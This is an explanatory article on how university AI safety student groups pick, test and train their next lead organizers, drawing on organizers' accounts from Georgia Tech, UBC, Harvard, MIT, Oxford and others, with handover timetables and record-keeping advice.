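# Organizer quality and succession planning in university AI safety groups

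## Why student AI safety groups depend on a few leaders

University AI safety groups are student clubs for people who think that advanced AI could do severe damage, including causing human extinction, and who may want to spend their careers preventing it. Volunteers run most of them. Any student who helps run a group is an organizer, and the lead organizer is responsible for the whole group. Since students graduate, every group has to keep replacing its lead organizer. Succession means finding and choosing the next one, and handover means passing work, knowledge and authority to that person. A group that does either badly can decline quickly after its best leader leaves.

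### What the groups do and how many there are

Most members join through an intro fellowship, a reading and discussion course that lasts several weeks. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe the one they ran at the University of British Columbia (UBC). Six to eight students met for two hours a week over a free dinner, read silently for about an hour and then discussed the reading. Groups usually also run reading groups for research papers, talks by outside speakers and socials. Organizers hold one-to-ones with members about their interests and plans, and they send the strongest members on to outside programs such as SPAR, which pairs part-time participants with remote research mentors, or MATS, a competitive research fellowship.

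All of this is field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety and training them in the hope that some go on to direct work, such as research, policy or operations on AI safety itself. In July 2026, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported that more than 15 of its members had gone into paid fellowships and full-time roles since its previous update. Its organizers called it an outlier year.

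The model came largely from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In 2022 there were more than 80 EA university groups. Only about 16 university groups ran a substantial AI safety program, and most of them were EA groups. The number running such a program rose to about 30 by November of that year and about 70 by 2024. Many of the newer groups split off from an EA group and have since become more independent.

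The figure of 70 is two years old, and there seems to be no newer worldwide total. Kairos, a nonprofit that funds and mentors organizers, went from supporting 15 organizers per semester to more than 100 (Kairos, 2026), but one group can have several organizers. In its fall 2025 round, Kairos had 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries. Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog counted groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities in the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* (July 2026). None of these counts includes groups that have closed.

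### Why leaders run out

University AI safety groups have more trouble finding people who can run them than students who want to join, and they keep losing capable organizers to ordinary parts of university life, such as graduation. One Yale club had far more applicants than the 25 people it admitted to its safety fellowship in fall 2025, according to the Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*.

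*Student groups should prioritize succession planning*, a post that draws on experience at Yale's EA group, lists the main causes: roughly a quarter of potential members leave every year, most groups go dormant over the summer, and leaders have little management experience and four or perhaps five years to learn. The estimate of a quarter assumes that one of four classes graduates each year. It may well be too low for AI safety groups, which can include many master's students. They usually leave within two years, while doctoral students stay longer. Georgia Tech's technical fellowship accepted about 58 people in fall 2025, including 18 undergraduates, 18 master's students and nine doctoral students.

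The summer gap does more harm than its three months suggest. A new lead organizer's first task is the autumn intake, when most students pick their clubs, and the previous organizer may have left campus by then. A bad autumn is hard to make up for in the spring. Applications to UBC's intro program fell from 58 in its first term to 26 in its second, and applications to Georgia Tech's technical fellowship fell from 150 to 88.

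Learning the subject also takes time. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* (2026) is a founder's account from George Washington University. The founder arrived in fall 2023, became interested in AI during 2024, took an online governance course, spent the summer of 2025 working for an AI safety nonprofit, launched the group in January 2026 and graduated that May. Announcing the group and recruiting a team took until late February, about a third of the semester. This case is somewhat extreme because the founder finished a year early, but Lucy and Josh also started UBC's group in their final year. They knew from the start that they would need successors and still found it hard to identify them. One of the 32 people they accepted in the first term wanted to lead a discussion group in the second.

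Groups can also lose leaders before they graduate. Kairos used to estimate that the most promising people it supported would take one to three years to start having an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, and reports that some students drop out of university to do direct work. The groups exist to prepare people for this work, but the members most ready for it are often the ones who could have led the group. Georgia Tech's organizers describe a student they met over dinner and made an organizer within about a week. The group had to fill his role after he went on to a fellowship, and he is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models.

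New groups depend on individuals even more. Chin and Rodskog say a group forms today only when a student has learned about AI safety at a university with no group to teach it, knows that outside support exists, and is willing to put in the hours and be "the AI safety person" on campus. They are betting that many more students could do this but haven't been asked. If they are right, part of the shortage exists because nobody has looked for these students, which would be encouraging for existing groups too.

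### How a leader's ability reaches the members

Organizers' accounts suggest that a student AI safety group doesn't largely run itself, even with a published curriculum, free food and outside funding. The accounts are fairly specific about where a leader is needed.

Organizers first have to decide whom to spend time on, because a few volunteers cannot give close attention to everybody. Georgia Tech's organizers, who advise other groups to build around exceptional people, admit that their selection is noisy and that they missed several great applicants in the fall because they had too few places. During the course, somebody has to notice which participants reason carefully, change their minds when the evidence changes and finish what they start, since those participants will get the introductions and recommendations. An organizer who knows little about the field is likely to assume that participants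 who talk fluently about it also understand it.

Groups also depend on their leaders for conversations, because the course alone seems to move few people toward a new career. Lucy and Josh anonymously surveyed participants on how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. On a five-point scale, the average rose from 3.41 after the first session to 3.69 after the last, while the median stayed at 3.5. Twenty-two people answered the first survey and 16 the second, so the small rise could simply mean that less interested participants had left.

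Georgia Tech's organizers argue that a person needs more than readings and talks to give up a default career, and that a one-to-one conversation shows what is stopping them. The obstacle might be money, family expectations, or the belief that paid AI safety jobs are out of reach. A well-informed organizer can suggest a program that takes beginners or a researcher to write to, or explain why the student's doubt is or isn't justified. An organizer without that knowledge can only offer encouragement. Georgia Tech's leadership holds about four such conversations a week with new people. It credits one of them with starting a long exchange with a student who went on to MATS and is now founding a research organization. That example was chosen because it succeeded, and nobody has published a count of the one-to-ones that led nowhere.

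An organizer's ability also shows in routine matters like punctuality. Students are comparing the club with prestigious alternatives, and a broken sign-up code or a chaotic meeting can drive them away before they hear its arguments. Even Georgia Tech's strong group had trouble keeping participants engaged. Its technical discussion groups ended the term at about half their starting size, though its policy groups kept 85%. Many participants stopped doing the reading, and the organizers are now considering moving it back into the sessions. Harvard's and MIT's organizers had recommended this in 2022, and organizers at a 2024 workshop backed it by nine votes to two. Clubs probably have to relearn such lessons because the people who learned them have graduated.

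Finally, competent organizers attract others. A team of four with uncertain funding put on UBC's launch event, which drew more than 50 people. Three attendees offered to volunteer, and two of them had joined the core team by the end of the year. Lucy and Josh say that "quality attracts quality", though they also credit luck in assembling the first four. A weak leader can drive good people away by putting on weak events. Able students come once and don't return, which leaves nobody good to take over.

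### The Harvard and MIT groups

All of this evidence comes from organizers explaining their own results, and it is hard to separate a leader's skill from a big campus or good timing. UBC, for example, has over 60,000 students, and its group started just as language models were becoming popular. The Harvard and MIT groups are a better test because they shared organizers and a curriculum but still had different results.

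In the autumn of 2022, a weekly paper-reading group of about 15 students grew into two large organizations within three months. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which the organizers wrote late that year, reports that over 230 people applied for the intro fellowship, about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 were still attending at the time of writing. The organizers attributed part of the success to "well-contextualized leadership", meaning that many of the people running the programs had done AI safety research themselves. All but one of the reading group facilitators had researched their group's topic, and most were doctoral students. The organizers thought this improved discussions and gave the programs credibility.

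Besides knowledge, these groups had over a dozen organizers who each worked more than ten hours a week, several of them close to full time, and Harvard's group had its own office. Retention was much worse at MIT than at Harvard. The organizers were unsure why, but suggested the lack of an office, a later start, fewer groups of friends joining together, and MIT students' particular dislike of reading groups. If largely the same people led both groups, leadership can't explain much of the gap. The organizers also faulted their own management, because they did not always know who was doing what. Their research experience had not taught them to run an organization of that size.

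Both groups are still active. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard group had 35 members and a fellowship of about 50 in March 2023. The group has since become the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), and a 2025 membership page puts it at around 95 members across Harvard's schools. According to AISST (2024), its members released more than 24 papers and governance works in the summer of 2024. At MIT, where retention had been the concern, MAIA now reports over 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni. Each group sets its own definition of membership, so the totals are hard to compare with each other or over time.

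None of the people named in the 2022 account sits on MAIA's current board, so the group has continued through at least one complete change of leaders. It had help that most clubs lack, because both groups are supported by a parent organization, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, that stays in place when students graduate. Georgia Tech's group has also changed leaders. Gaurav Sett, who founded it in 2022, has moved on to doctoral study elsewhere, and a ten-member board now runs it, according to Georgia Tech's news pages.

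The University of Pennsylvania's group was quite active until late 2024 and then lapsed. *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* (Hazem and galchen2, 2026) describes a campus with an AI major, a research center for trustworthy AI and an active EA group. Two students entering their second year are restarting the group, and in August 2026 they were still regaining access to its old email account, Slack workspace and data. Hazem and galchen2 give no reason for the lapse, so it would be wrong to call it a failed handover, but a lack of interest on campus seems an unlikely explanation.

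### How likely a group is to last

Organizers regard succession as a problem. In 2024, people from 13 AI safety groups pooled their views through a virtual meeting in June, written retrospectives from seven universities, and a discussion among about 15 organizers at a workshop in August. In the resulting list of lessons, "Succession planning is a significant challenge for groups" is rated "Confident", between "Very Confident" and "Uncertain", with no explanation. The workshop organizers voted on 21 claims, but none was about succession, so the rating is best read as a shared impression. It also comes only from groups that were still active, because collapsed groups had nobody to contribute.

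Nobody appears to have published a survival rate for these groups, but a hypothetical example shows why handovers matter. If a group changes leaders once a year, each handover independently succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ends the group, then the chance of surviving five handovers is *p*⁵.

| Chance that each handover succeeds | Chance of surviving five | Expected closures per year among 70 groups |
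|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 14 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 3 to 4 |

If each yearly handover had a 90% chance of success, about two in five groups would close within five years. In practice, a failed handover doesn't always close a group. Some groups continue for years in a state that *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* calls "fizzling out", where they are of little value to members and unattractive to newcomers. Others restart, as Penn's is doing. Success rates also differ between groups. If every group had a rate of 0.80, about 33% would survive five handovers. If half had a rate of 0.95 and half 0.65, the average would still be 0.80, but about 44% would survive, because most of the stronger groups would last.

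The same arithmetic shows the risk of depending on one person. If a group has a single possible successor at each handover, who works out with probability 0.8, its chance of surviving five handovers is about 33%. With two, either of whom could lead, the chance that at least one works out is 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, and the chance of surviving five handovers rises to about 82%. This assumes the two succeed or fail independently, so the chance is a good deal lower if they are friends in the same graduating class who are applying for the same summer fellowships.

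## Finding and testing the next lead organizer

Organizers, funders and advisers broadly agree that possible successors should be reliable, show good judgement, know enough about AI safety, get on with people, have the time and want the job. This advice comes from experience, and nobody seems to have checked whether groups that follow it end up with better leaders.

### What the job requires

People disagree more about which of these qualities matter most. Kairos sets a modest bar for knowledge. In *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, which advertises its funding and mentorship program for organizers, Kairos asks for a strong interest in AI safety and enough knowledge "to explain core AI risk concerns to a beginner".

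Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel were stricter in 2022, when they explained how Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, decided which student organizers to fund. Bergal wanted people who were open-minded and truth-seeking, who understood their group's subject or at least knew the limits of their understanding, who cared about the group, and who had enough social skill not to put others off. She considered ambition, friendliness and conscientiousness useful but not essential. She was wary of ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the material, because they could misrepresent it to more people. The foundation had offered money to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly. A funder can perhaps treat conscientiousness as secondary, but a group is choosing the person responsible for getting practical tasks done, such as booking rooms.

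In *WAISI needs a smoother journey from "new" to "experienced"*, Jeremy Kintana draws on running the University of Wisconsin's AI safety group and reduces the choice to whether the person cares and whether they can do the job. Kintana guesses that caring is 90% of what matters in a student group, but adds that competence counts for more in senior roles. For a lead organizer, 90% is therefore probably too high.

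The most enthusiastic member is often the wrong choice for the next lead organizer. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* warns that groups tend to hand over to whoever is most excited, and that excitement and skill don't always coincide. A student can also be excited about AI safety without being excited about running a club. Antonio Azevedo spent two months interviewing organizers and mentors for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA student groups. In *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession*, Azevedo reports that some organizers had assumed their most engaged members would naturally take over, while others had settled on a successor without asking why that person had agreed.

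The best researcher knows the subject well, but leading the group takes time away from their research. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advises organizers who do useful research not to give up full-time research for more organizing. Azevedo acknowledges that a student may do more good by leaving for direct work. A strong researcher who doesn't want to lead can still mentor a project or run a reading group.

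### How Oxford ended up with a reluctant leader

Oxford's AI safety group recruited for research and then had to find an organizer. The student who took over wrote about it in *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*. The group, part of a larger student AI society, ran weekly talks, socials with free food, reading groups, and research "labs" in which members spent about five hours a week for eight weeks on a small project.

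The organizers had set out to attract clever technical students who were interested in research, and the group had many of them when it needed a new leader. Most were disorganized, and all thought research was cooler and higher-status than building a community. The author was already busy and stressed and wasn't excited about the group, but took over as leader because nobody else seemed willing. By their own account, the author had little talent for management but was still among the best candidates.

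The new leader continued the previous year's plan without examining it much. The plan included talks that took a lot of effort, although the most engaged members would have been happy with just the socials. Reading groups and research sprints were fun to run, but the logistics were stressful. The leader put up posters and emailed the university themselves because they were reluctant to give unpleasant jobs to friends. After about a month the excitement had gone and the leader kept working out of obligation, which they found very hard to admit to the rest of the team.

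The next handover went very well, which the author attributes to luck. This is one person's memory of one year, and the author warns that the other organizers might disagree completely. Still, it is easy to believe that whom a group recruits now partly determines who can lead it in two years. The author wishes the group had looked from the first day for people who enjoy organizing, and had asked Oxford's EA group for help even though asking felt embarrassing.

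### Ten volunteers and no leader

A group can have plenty of willing helpers and still have nobody to lead it. In *10 mistakes I made during our uni group succession*, Güney Türker describes trying to leave a vegan student club he had founded. He assumed that one of his roughly ten motivated volunteers would take over, but none of them was suitable. Some had other priorities, and some were glad to help but didn't want to be in charge.

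Türker then put all his hopes on one volunteer. She was responsible and took on many tasks, but she worried constantly about her schoolwork, did not want to be visible, and was losing interest in the club. He kept encouraging her but never told her he wanted her to be the next leader, because he was afraid of scaring her off. She eventually left the club.

Türker thinks desperation blinded him. He had no other candidate, so he treated each sign of reluctance as something more encouragement could fix. He had also been looking mainly among first-year students who already came to the club. His eventual successor was a friend of a vegan friend, and she was neither a first-year nor involved in the club. The club survived and was running good events when he wrote about it.

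The volunteer had passed every test Türker set her. The tests showed only that she would do what he asked, not whether she wanted to lead, which he could have learned by asking her.

### How to test candidates

Türker learned from this and began to gather a large pool of interested people and offer them steadily larger responsibilities. His experience suggests also talking openly with them about the role before those responsibilities become serious, and making a decision at the end.

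Most groups will look first to graduates of their intro fellowship, but few of those graduates are likely to become engaged members. Yixiong and Parv estimate in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that over 90% of Georgia Tech's organizers and engaged members in 2024–25 had come through the fellowship, while under 20% of fellows became engaged. The group ran 16 discussion groups of six to eight students, or roughly 100 to 130 people, so it gained perhaps 25 engaged members at most. A club that runs two such groups could expect about three, and they might not want to organize.

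It therefore makes sense to search more widely. Türker suggests friends of members and people who are active in other clubs. Kintana wants fellowship facilitators to point out promising participants, since the facilitators have just spent eight weeks with them. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to found new groups, asks for referrals even when the chance of success is low. It also wants to meet students who don't want to found a group but might know someone who does. An existing group could ask its members for referrals in the same way.

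A public appeal also takes little effort. In *EA @ University of Illinois is looking for new board members*, Mayank, a final-year student, asked for new organizers because the current ones were about to graduate. The group had introduced about 30 people to EA but had struggled to keep them. An online post only helps if someone at the university reads it, so the appeal should probably go to campus mailing lists as well.

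Yixiong and Parv recommend recruiting first-year students, partly because those who work out can stay longer. They also recommend graduate students, whom they find better qualified and less flaky. A doctoral student may have these strengths and also stay longer, if their research leaves them the time.

The next step is to give candidates real work. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative now takes on an initial set of prospective organizers for a two-week trial and keeps those who meet its standard. The trial shows how quickly candidates reply and finish tasks, whether they take initiative, how they work with the team, and whether they care enough to put in the hours. The group's organizers say applications and interviews rarely reveal these things. In their own research projects, students had found it easy to say yes at first and slack off later.

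Kintana wanted Wisconsin to copy the trial for every role, partly because it would give the group fair grounds for turning people down. A group of almost any size could run one. One candidate might arrange the food and room for an event, and another might follow up with everyone who missed a session. But two weeks is too short to show whether someone will still be motivated in the spring or can decide which programs to drop. A possible lead organizer should also run something for a whole term, including the dull parts.

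Georgia Tech's group pairs each new organizer with an experienced one for a 15- to 30-minute conversation every week or two. Its leaders also hold about four one-to-ones a week with newcomers, or more than 50 in a 14-week term, which helps them find candidates.

The group's 15 or more placements in 2025–26 are weak evidence for its way of choosing organizers, because they come from one outlier year with no comparison group. Placements also measure members' careers, which are a poor guide to whether the new organizers can run a club. The organizers recommend telling promising people that they would make good organizers, because raising someone's ambitions is "often a self-fulfilling prophecy". If so, the results don't show whether the group is good at spotting talent or whether the chosen students did well because of the attention they received.

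Türker also suggests how to raise the subject. The lead organizer mentions what the candidate has done so far, says it made them think the candidate could lead next, adds that there is no pressure, and asks what the candidate thinks. An interested candidate tries a few of the leader's tasks, then becomes co-leader and gradually takes on more. Either person can stop at any point. Azevedo's findings suggest also asking what the candidate thinks the group is for and what else they might do next year. Given what happened at Oxford, it would be worth asking whether the candidate would still want the job if somebody else were available.

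Then the lead organizer has to decide whether the candidate suits the role, and it helps to set a date for the decision in advance. Türker recommends asking what evidence there is for and against. By the tenth attempt to encourage someone, it is fairly clear whether they suit the role.

### How many candidates to try

To estimate roughly how many candidates a group needs, suppose each has a 30% chance of working out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* candidates works out is then 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is about 66% for three candidates and 88% for six. Each extra candidate helps less than the last, with the third adding about 15 percentage points and the sixth only five. The 30% is invented, but the same pattern holds for other values.

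A group needs fewer candidates if each one is more likely to work out. Three people with a 51% chance each are about as likely to produce at least one successor as six people with a 30% chance each. An early conversation about the role helps because it rules out people who would never have said yes, leaving the organizer more time for those who might.

Candidates from the same graduating class don't drop out independently. They might all go abroad in the same term, for example. Suppose a class is equally likely to have a good year, in which each candidate has a 50% chance of staying, or a bad year, in which each has a 10% chance. Each candidate's average chance is still 30%.

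| Candidates | Chance that at least one works out |
|---|---|
| Three, all independent | 66% |
| Three from one class | 57% |
| Six, all independent | 88% |
| Six from one class | 73% |
| Three from each of two classes | 82% |

The last row assumes that the two classes have good and bad years independently. Searching both classes recovers more than half of what the group loses by relying on one. It also helps with the next handover, because a leader and deputies from the same class will graduate together and leave the group with the same problem again.

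### One leader, a team or separate projects

The choice of successor also depends on what the group asks that person to do. With a single leader, everybody knows who is responsible, and decisions are quick. But the leader needs nearly every skill on the list. If they fall ill or lose interest, the group stops.

Leaders are easier to find when a team shares the work. *A Possible Committee Structure for Larger EA (Uni) Groups* starts from the suspicion that people with knowledge, organization, social skill, judgement and time are very rare, while people with two of these are fairly common. It proposes dividing the work among a president, a mentor for engaged members, a fellowship organizer who handles logistics, and an outreach organizer who runs events for newcomers. Only the mentor needs deep knowledge. New members can start in outreach, move on to the fellowship after showing they are reliable,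 and become mentors once they know more. This progression also lets the group test future leaders.

The plan needs at least three capable people. One weak organizer can hold back the rest, and organizers who work separately may struggle to cover for each other. The plan's author had never tried it, but there is some practical support for the general idea. Türker says both of his successors were more comfortable accepting the role because they would have a team they trusted. Testing candidates tends to produce such a team, since those who don't become leader can often do something else well. Bergal was also willing to relax the requirements on knowledge and truth-seeking for an organizer whose colleagues were strong in both and wanted that person on the team.

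The third option is to let people run their own projects with little central control. Oxford's group drifted toward this. Its former leader wishes it had gone further and thinks its biggest successes came from members who took charge of one thing they loved. At UBC, Lucy and Josh gave each program its own lead while Lucy was away on a research fellowship, and found that most needed little oversight.

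Türker's experience suggests the opposite. He first planned to leave the vegan club to trained volunteers with good systems but no leader, and he later considered this his most damaging mistake. Without someone to start things and delegate, he says, people don't act because they are unsure whether they are allowed to.

These accounts are compatible, because Oxford and UBC both still had leaders while members ran their own projects. At Oxford, the leader did the chores that no project owner wanted. Projects can probably run without a leader for a while, but somebody still has to find next year's project owners. For most groups, the sensible default is one lead organizer with a small team whose members each own a program. Azevedo warns against spending too long on exactly how to divide roles, because organizers who do this spend less time working with their successors.

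### The risk of rewarding agreement

Organizers who pick out a few people for special attention risk favoring those who agree with them. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), by a former president of Columbia's EA group, describes how this can happen. Three months after getting involved, the author flew to a conference and a retreat in California, where almost everyone said AI safety was the most important cause. The author came home convinced and soon became president. Looking back, the author felt that people had rewarded the conclusion without asking for the reasoning.

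The new president then did the same to others. At the end of an intro fellowship, two of the five participants named AI safety as the most pressing problem, though neither had a background in AI. The president steered those two toward conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and didn't follow up with the other three. If this happens every term, the group fills with people who share its organizers' views, and the next leader comes from among them.

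Several people who replied disagreed with parts of this. One said that two out of five is hardly evidence of groupthink. Another said that students don't need a degree in climate science to care about climate change. An organizer at the University of Waterloo had seen none of these problems, though that group ran no intro fellowship and only supported members' projects. But another former organizer reported an almost identical experience and had also left. The Columbia author conceded that facilitators may matter less than the essay implies, because the people who stay often held similar views beforehand. That weakens the claim that facilitators persuade members, but it doesn't help much with succession, since the candidates are just as uniform either way.

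The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of EA, was sympathetic. He noted that a group can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He mainly suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, separate from EA. Many student groups have since moved in that direction. Students who join an AI safety club know what it is about, which answers the complaint that EA groups presented themselves as neutral. They can still feel pressure to agree, perhaps even more than in an EA group, because sceptics have less reason to join.

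The head of CEA's university groups team said her team tries to check that organizers understand the arguments for their claims and the common arguments against them, partly by raising counterarguments in interviews. Roughly the most common reason the team turned groups down was that their organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding them. She admitted that the screening sometimes lets the wrong people through.

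A student group can do much the same in a one-to-one by asking a candidate to explain in their own words why AI might be dangerous, and then to give the best argument that it isn't. A candidate who has doubts and can explain them may be a better choice than one who repeats the curriculum fluently. It would also help if someone other than the current leader held some of these conversations, and if the group kept inviting the participants who left the fellowship unconvinced.

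Georgia Tech's organizers defend concentrating on a few people by noting that almost every member who completed a competitive fellowship or seems likely to stay in the field showed early interest in AI safety. But organizers who invest in students with early interest will naturally see those students succeed. They would learn more by giving the same attention to a few capable students who took longer to become interested, and seeing how many went on to lead.

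## Handing over the work: timetable, training and records

After someone agrees to take over a group, the current leader has to teach them the job, and leaders tend to leave too little time for it. Most of the evidence comes from Azevedo, who conducted interviews for CEA and also drew on comments from CEA staff and from mentors in the Organizer Support Program (OSP), CEA's mentorship program for EA group organizers. Azevedo reports "moderate confidence" in the findings and calls them best guesses. The advice on handover is less certain, because Azevedo was still collecting feedback on it. The research covers only EA groups and doesn't compare groups that followed the advice with groups that ignored it.

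### Where handovers go wrong

Azevedo describes four common ways a change of leaders fails. Some leaders don't see it coming, often because they talk to members too rarely to know who might take over. Others know that succession can be slow but think their own group is an exception, and they overrate how much their chosen successor wants the job. Some choose a good successor but train them badly, so the new leader starts without access to the group's documents, spends money poorly or doesn't know whom to talk to in the university administration. Finally, leaders can follow general advice and miss an obstacle on their own campus. For example, if many third-year students go abroad in the spring, the group may need to find its next leader well before then.

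Azevedo also noticed that a group's quality tends to drop right after a change of leaders, though perhaps only for a while. The new leader is not necessarily to blame. Lucy and Josh heard from other AI safety groups that far fewer students usually sign up in the second term than in the first, so someone who takes over in January will probably see fewer sign-ups than their predecessor did in September, however well they do the job.

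### A timetable for a leader who graduates in June 2028

Azevedo's rule of thumb is to start planning the succession one to one and a half years before leaving, and to be only an adviser by the last term. A lead organizer who graduates in June 2028 could apply it like this:

| Period | Current leader | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2027 | Talks to candidates, gives them real work and settles on one by the end of term | Runs something small for the whole term |
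| Summer 2027 | Shares the accounts and writes down how the autumn intake works | Helps plan the intake |
| September to December 2027 | Runs the intake with the successor, then hands over one program at a time | Takes over the socials in October, the reading group in November and the budget in December |
| January to June 2028 | Advises only | Leads the group, including the spring intro fellowship |
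| Autumn 2028 | Has graduated, but still answers questions | Runs the main intake without the old leader on campus |

Starting in January 2027 leaves time to recover if something goes wrong. If the successor loses interest in October, the leader still has eight months on campus and may know a second candidate from the spring search. The successor can also help with one autumn intake before running one. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, the former leader of Oxford's group advises planning succession early and acting on the plan, so these dates should probably go in the group's calendar.

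The successor's own graduation date also affects how soon they must look for a replacement. A successor who graduates in June 2029 and follows the same rule has to start looking as soon as they take charge in January 2028, while a successor who graduates in 2030 has a year to learn the job first. One for the World (OFTW), whose student chapters recruit people to pledge donations against extreme poverty, tells its leaders to look for replacements from their first autumn in charge. It suggests leading for about one year and never more than two, because of the risk of burnout.

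Yale's EA group hands over even earlier. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* reports that the main organizer traditionally spends their whole final year as an adviser. It credits this tradition with increasing the group's capacity but gives no figures. Under this schedule, a leader who graduates in June 2028 would have to hand over by September 2027, so the search and training would have to fit into the preceding eight months. The new leader would run their first autumn intake while the old one was still on campus, and the old leader would have more time for a thesis or job applications.

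The drawback is a year without the group's most experienced organizer in charge. That seems worth accepting if a good successor is ready. If keeping to the schedule would mean promoting someone unsuitable, the group should wait until the last term.

### When there is less time

A student on a one-year master's course can't follow Azevedo's rule, because they would have to start looking for a successor before they arrived. OFTW's full-year plan suits them better. Under it, leaders announce at the first team meeting of the autumn that their positions will open at the end of the year. They approach likely candidates around the chapter's autumn pledge drive, confirm the new leaders in the spring and hand over all operations before the spring drive, so the new leaders can practise under supervision. An AI safety group could approach candidates near the end of its autumn intro fellowship and hand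 over everything by the start of the last term.

OFTW also recommends that a chapter always have two leaders, at least one of whom isn't graduating that year. A master's student could co-lead with a second-year undergraduate or a doctoral student, who would still be there the following autumn.

For leaders with only one term left, OFTW has a shorter plan:

1. At the first team meeting, announce that the leadership positions will be available at the end of term.
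2. Within a month, ask the best candidates privately whether they might be interested.
3. Two to four weeks later, confirm a successor, or ask the next-best candidates if the first ones have said no.
4. List every task that the leader does in a week, and introduce the successor to a new one each week.
5. Write a transition guide, and hand over all operations before the term's main campaign.

The schedule is tight. OFTW lists about a dozen examples of weekly tasks, including writing meeting agendas, interviewing prospective members and keeping the club's paperwork current. A leader who takes the full month and confirms a successor two to four weeks later has six to eight weeks left of a 14-week term, and would have to introduce up to two tasks a week to cover them all. It makes sense to start with tasks nobody else in the group can do, such as dealing with the funder, and to leave classroom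 announcements until last.

OFTW expects its leaders to spend two to four hours a week on the chapter. Many organizers at the Harvard and MIT groups worked much longer hours, so the leader of a large AI safety group will probably need longer to hand over. A smaller group might complete the handover in a term by dropping a program or two.

OFTW advises a leader who has to step down immediately to ask each board member individually whether they want the job. If nobody does, the leader should advertise it to five to ten mailing lists and at least five other clubs. OFTW's staff help manage these emergencies, but an AI safety group may have nobody to help unless it already belongs to a mentorship program.

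### Training by working together

Organizers often concentrate on the logistics of a handover and spend too little time working with the successor. Azevedo thinks this shared time may be what keeps the successor motivated. Azevedo recommends that the successor become the main organizer of some of the group's events, and that the leader meet them at a fixed time every week to help.

Suppose the successor is organizing a talk. At their first meeting, the successor and the leader could choose a speaker and draft the invitation, and the leader could explain why the last talk drew a small audience. A week later they could go over the room and the publicity. Lucy and Josh wasted 10 to 15 minutes of everyone's time at one UBC event because they hadn't tested the audio for a speaker on Zoom. A successor is more likely to remember a story like that if they hear it while planning their own talk. The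 leader can then help less with the next talk.

OFTW recommends a trial semester in which the future leader does a large share of the work before formally taking over. They might run a board meeting, make the opening remarks at an event or interview new members. OFTW also wants them to join the outgoing leader's calls with its staff. An AI safety organizer could likewise include their successor in calls with a funder or mentor, so that the funder or mentor already knows the successor when the organizer graduates.

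The outgoing leader and successor can also use their weekly meetings to discuss what the group is for. Azevedo warns that successors who haven't formed their own view of this can do poor work when they take over, for example at the fair where clubs recruit students. A leader with exams coming up may find it quicker to organize an event alone, which is another reason to start the handover before the last term.

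### How Türker got in his successor's way

A leader can also stay involved for too long. After his first candidate left, Türker found a good successor for his vegan club, and she began to take on responsibilities. But he still called the meetings, drafted the plans and delegated the work. She didn't get used to doing these things, and the volunteers continued to think of him as the leader.

He also talked too much in meetings. He had been in the club longest and had recruited and mentored everyone else, so nobody challenged his proposals and they became the plan. When he kept quiet, his successor and the others started offering ideas and became much more motivated. He had also been stepping in whenever something went wrong, and people had stopped trying to solve problems because they knew he would.

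Türker thinks he behaved this way partly because he had tied his self-worth to the club. He believed that if it failed after he left, everyone would know he was incompetent. He also assumed that only someone as obsessed as he was could run it. He became a perfectionist and a micromanager, which damaged his relationship with his successor, and he began to hate something he had been passionate about. He eventually accepted that the club might fail, and he left. The new organizers weren't obsessed, and by his account they were doing fine or even better than he had.

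He advises the old leader to list the managerial tasks, help the new leader learn them and then stop doing them. The old leader should also say in advance that they won't step in when something goes wrong. Similarly, oikos International's *organize HANDOVERS*, a guide for another network of student chapters, advises old and new leaders to agree on boundaries, because "support ≠ control".

Azevedo, however, wants the old leader to keep enough time free to intervene when needed. How much intervention is reasonable probably depends on how much the group could lose. It loses only an evening to a badly attended social, and the successor learns something from it, but a missed funding deadline could mean a year without free dinners. An adviser who sees that a deadline is likely to be missed should warn the successor clearly, which Türker would allow, and should probably help if the warning doesn't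 work.

Türker says these lessons made the handover of his other group, an EA club, much easier. A different successor might have made it easier anyway, but his account of the vegan club is persuasive because the volunteers' behavior changed when his did.

### What to write down

The successor will also need written records, especially once the old leader has left. Advice for AI safety groups and guides for student clubs in general largely agree on what these should contain:

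| Record | What to include |
|---|---|
| Roles | What each organizer does, how long it takes and when in the year it happens |
| Accounts and passwords | Email, website, chat workspace, mailing lists and shared files, with every login in a shared password manager |
| Budget | What each program cost, what the funder allows and how to claim expenses |
| University contacts | Who deals with registration, rooms and department newsletters, and which professors have helped |
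| Checklists | The steps for anything the group repeats, such as a retreat or publicity for the intro fellowship |
| Past failures | What the group tried, what happened and why the organizers think it failed |

When new organizers tried to restart Penn's group, they found that it had lost all of its accounts. *Yearly Transition Steps*, by pdhyani at Michigan's student newspaper, lists the technical jobs for each change of leaders, including adding the new people to the password manager and renewing email groups before they expire. OFTW suggests putting passwords in the transition guide, but a password manager is safer because people copy and forward documents. The University of Toronto encourages new officers to change the passwords each year.

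Budget records are more useful if they include prices. Lucy and Josh paid 10 to 13 Canadian dollars per person for each dinner, so feeding a discussion group of eight people for seven weeks would cost roughly 560 to 730 dollars. They recommend budgeting by program instead of by month, and telling organizers clearly which expenses the group will reimburse.

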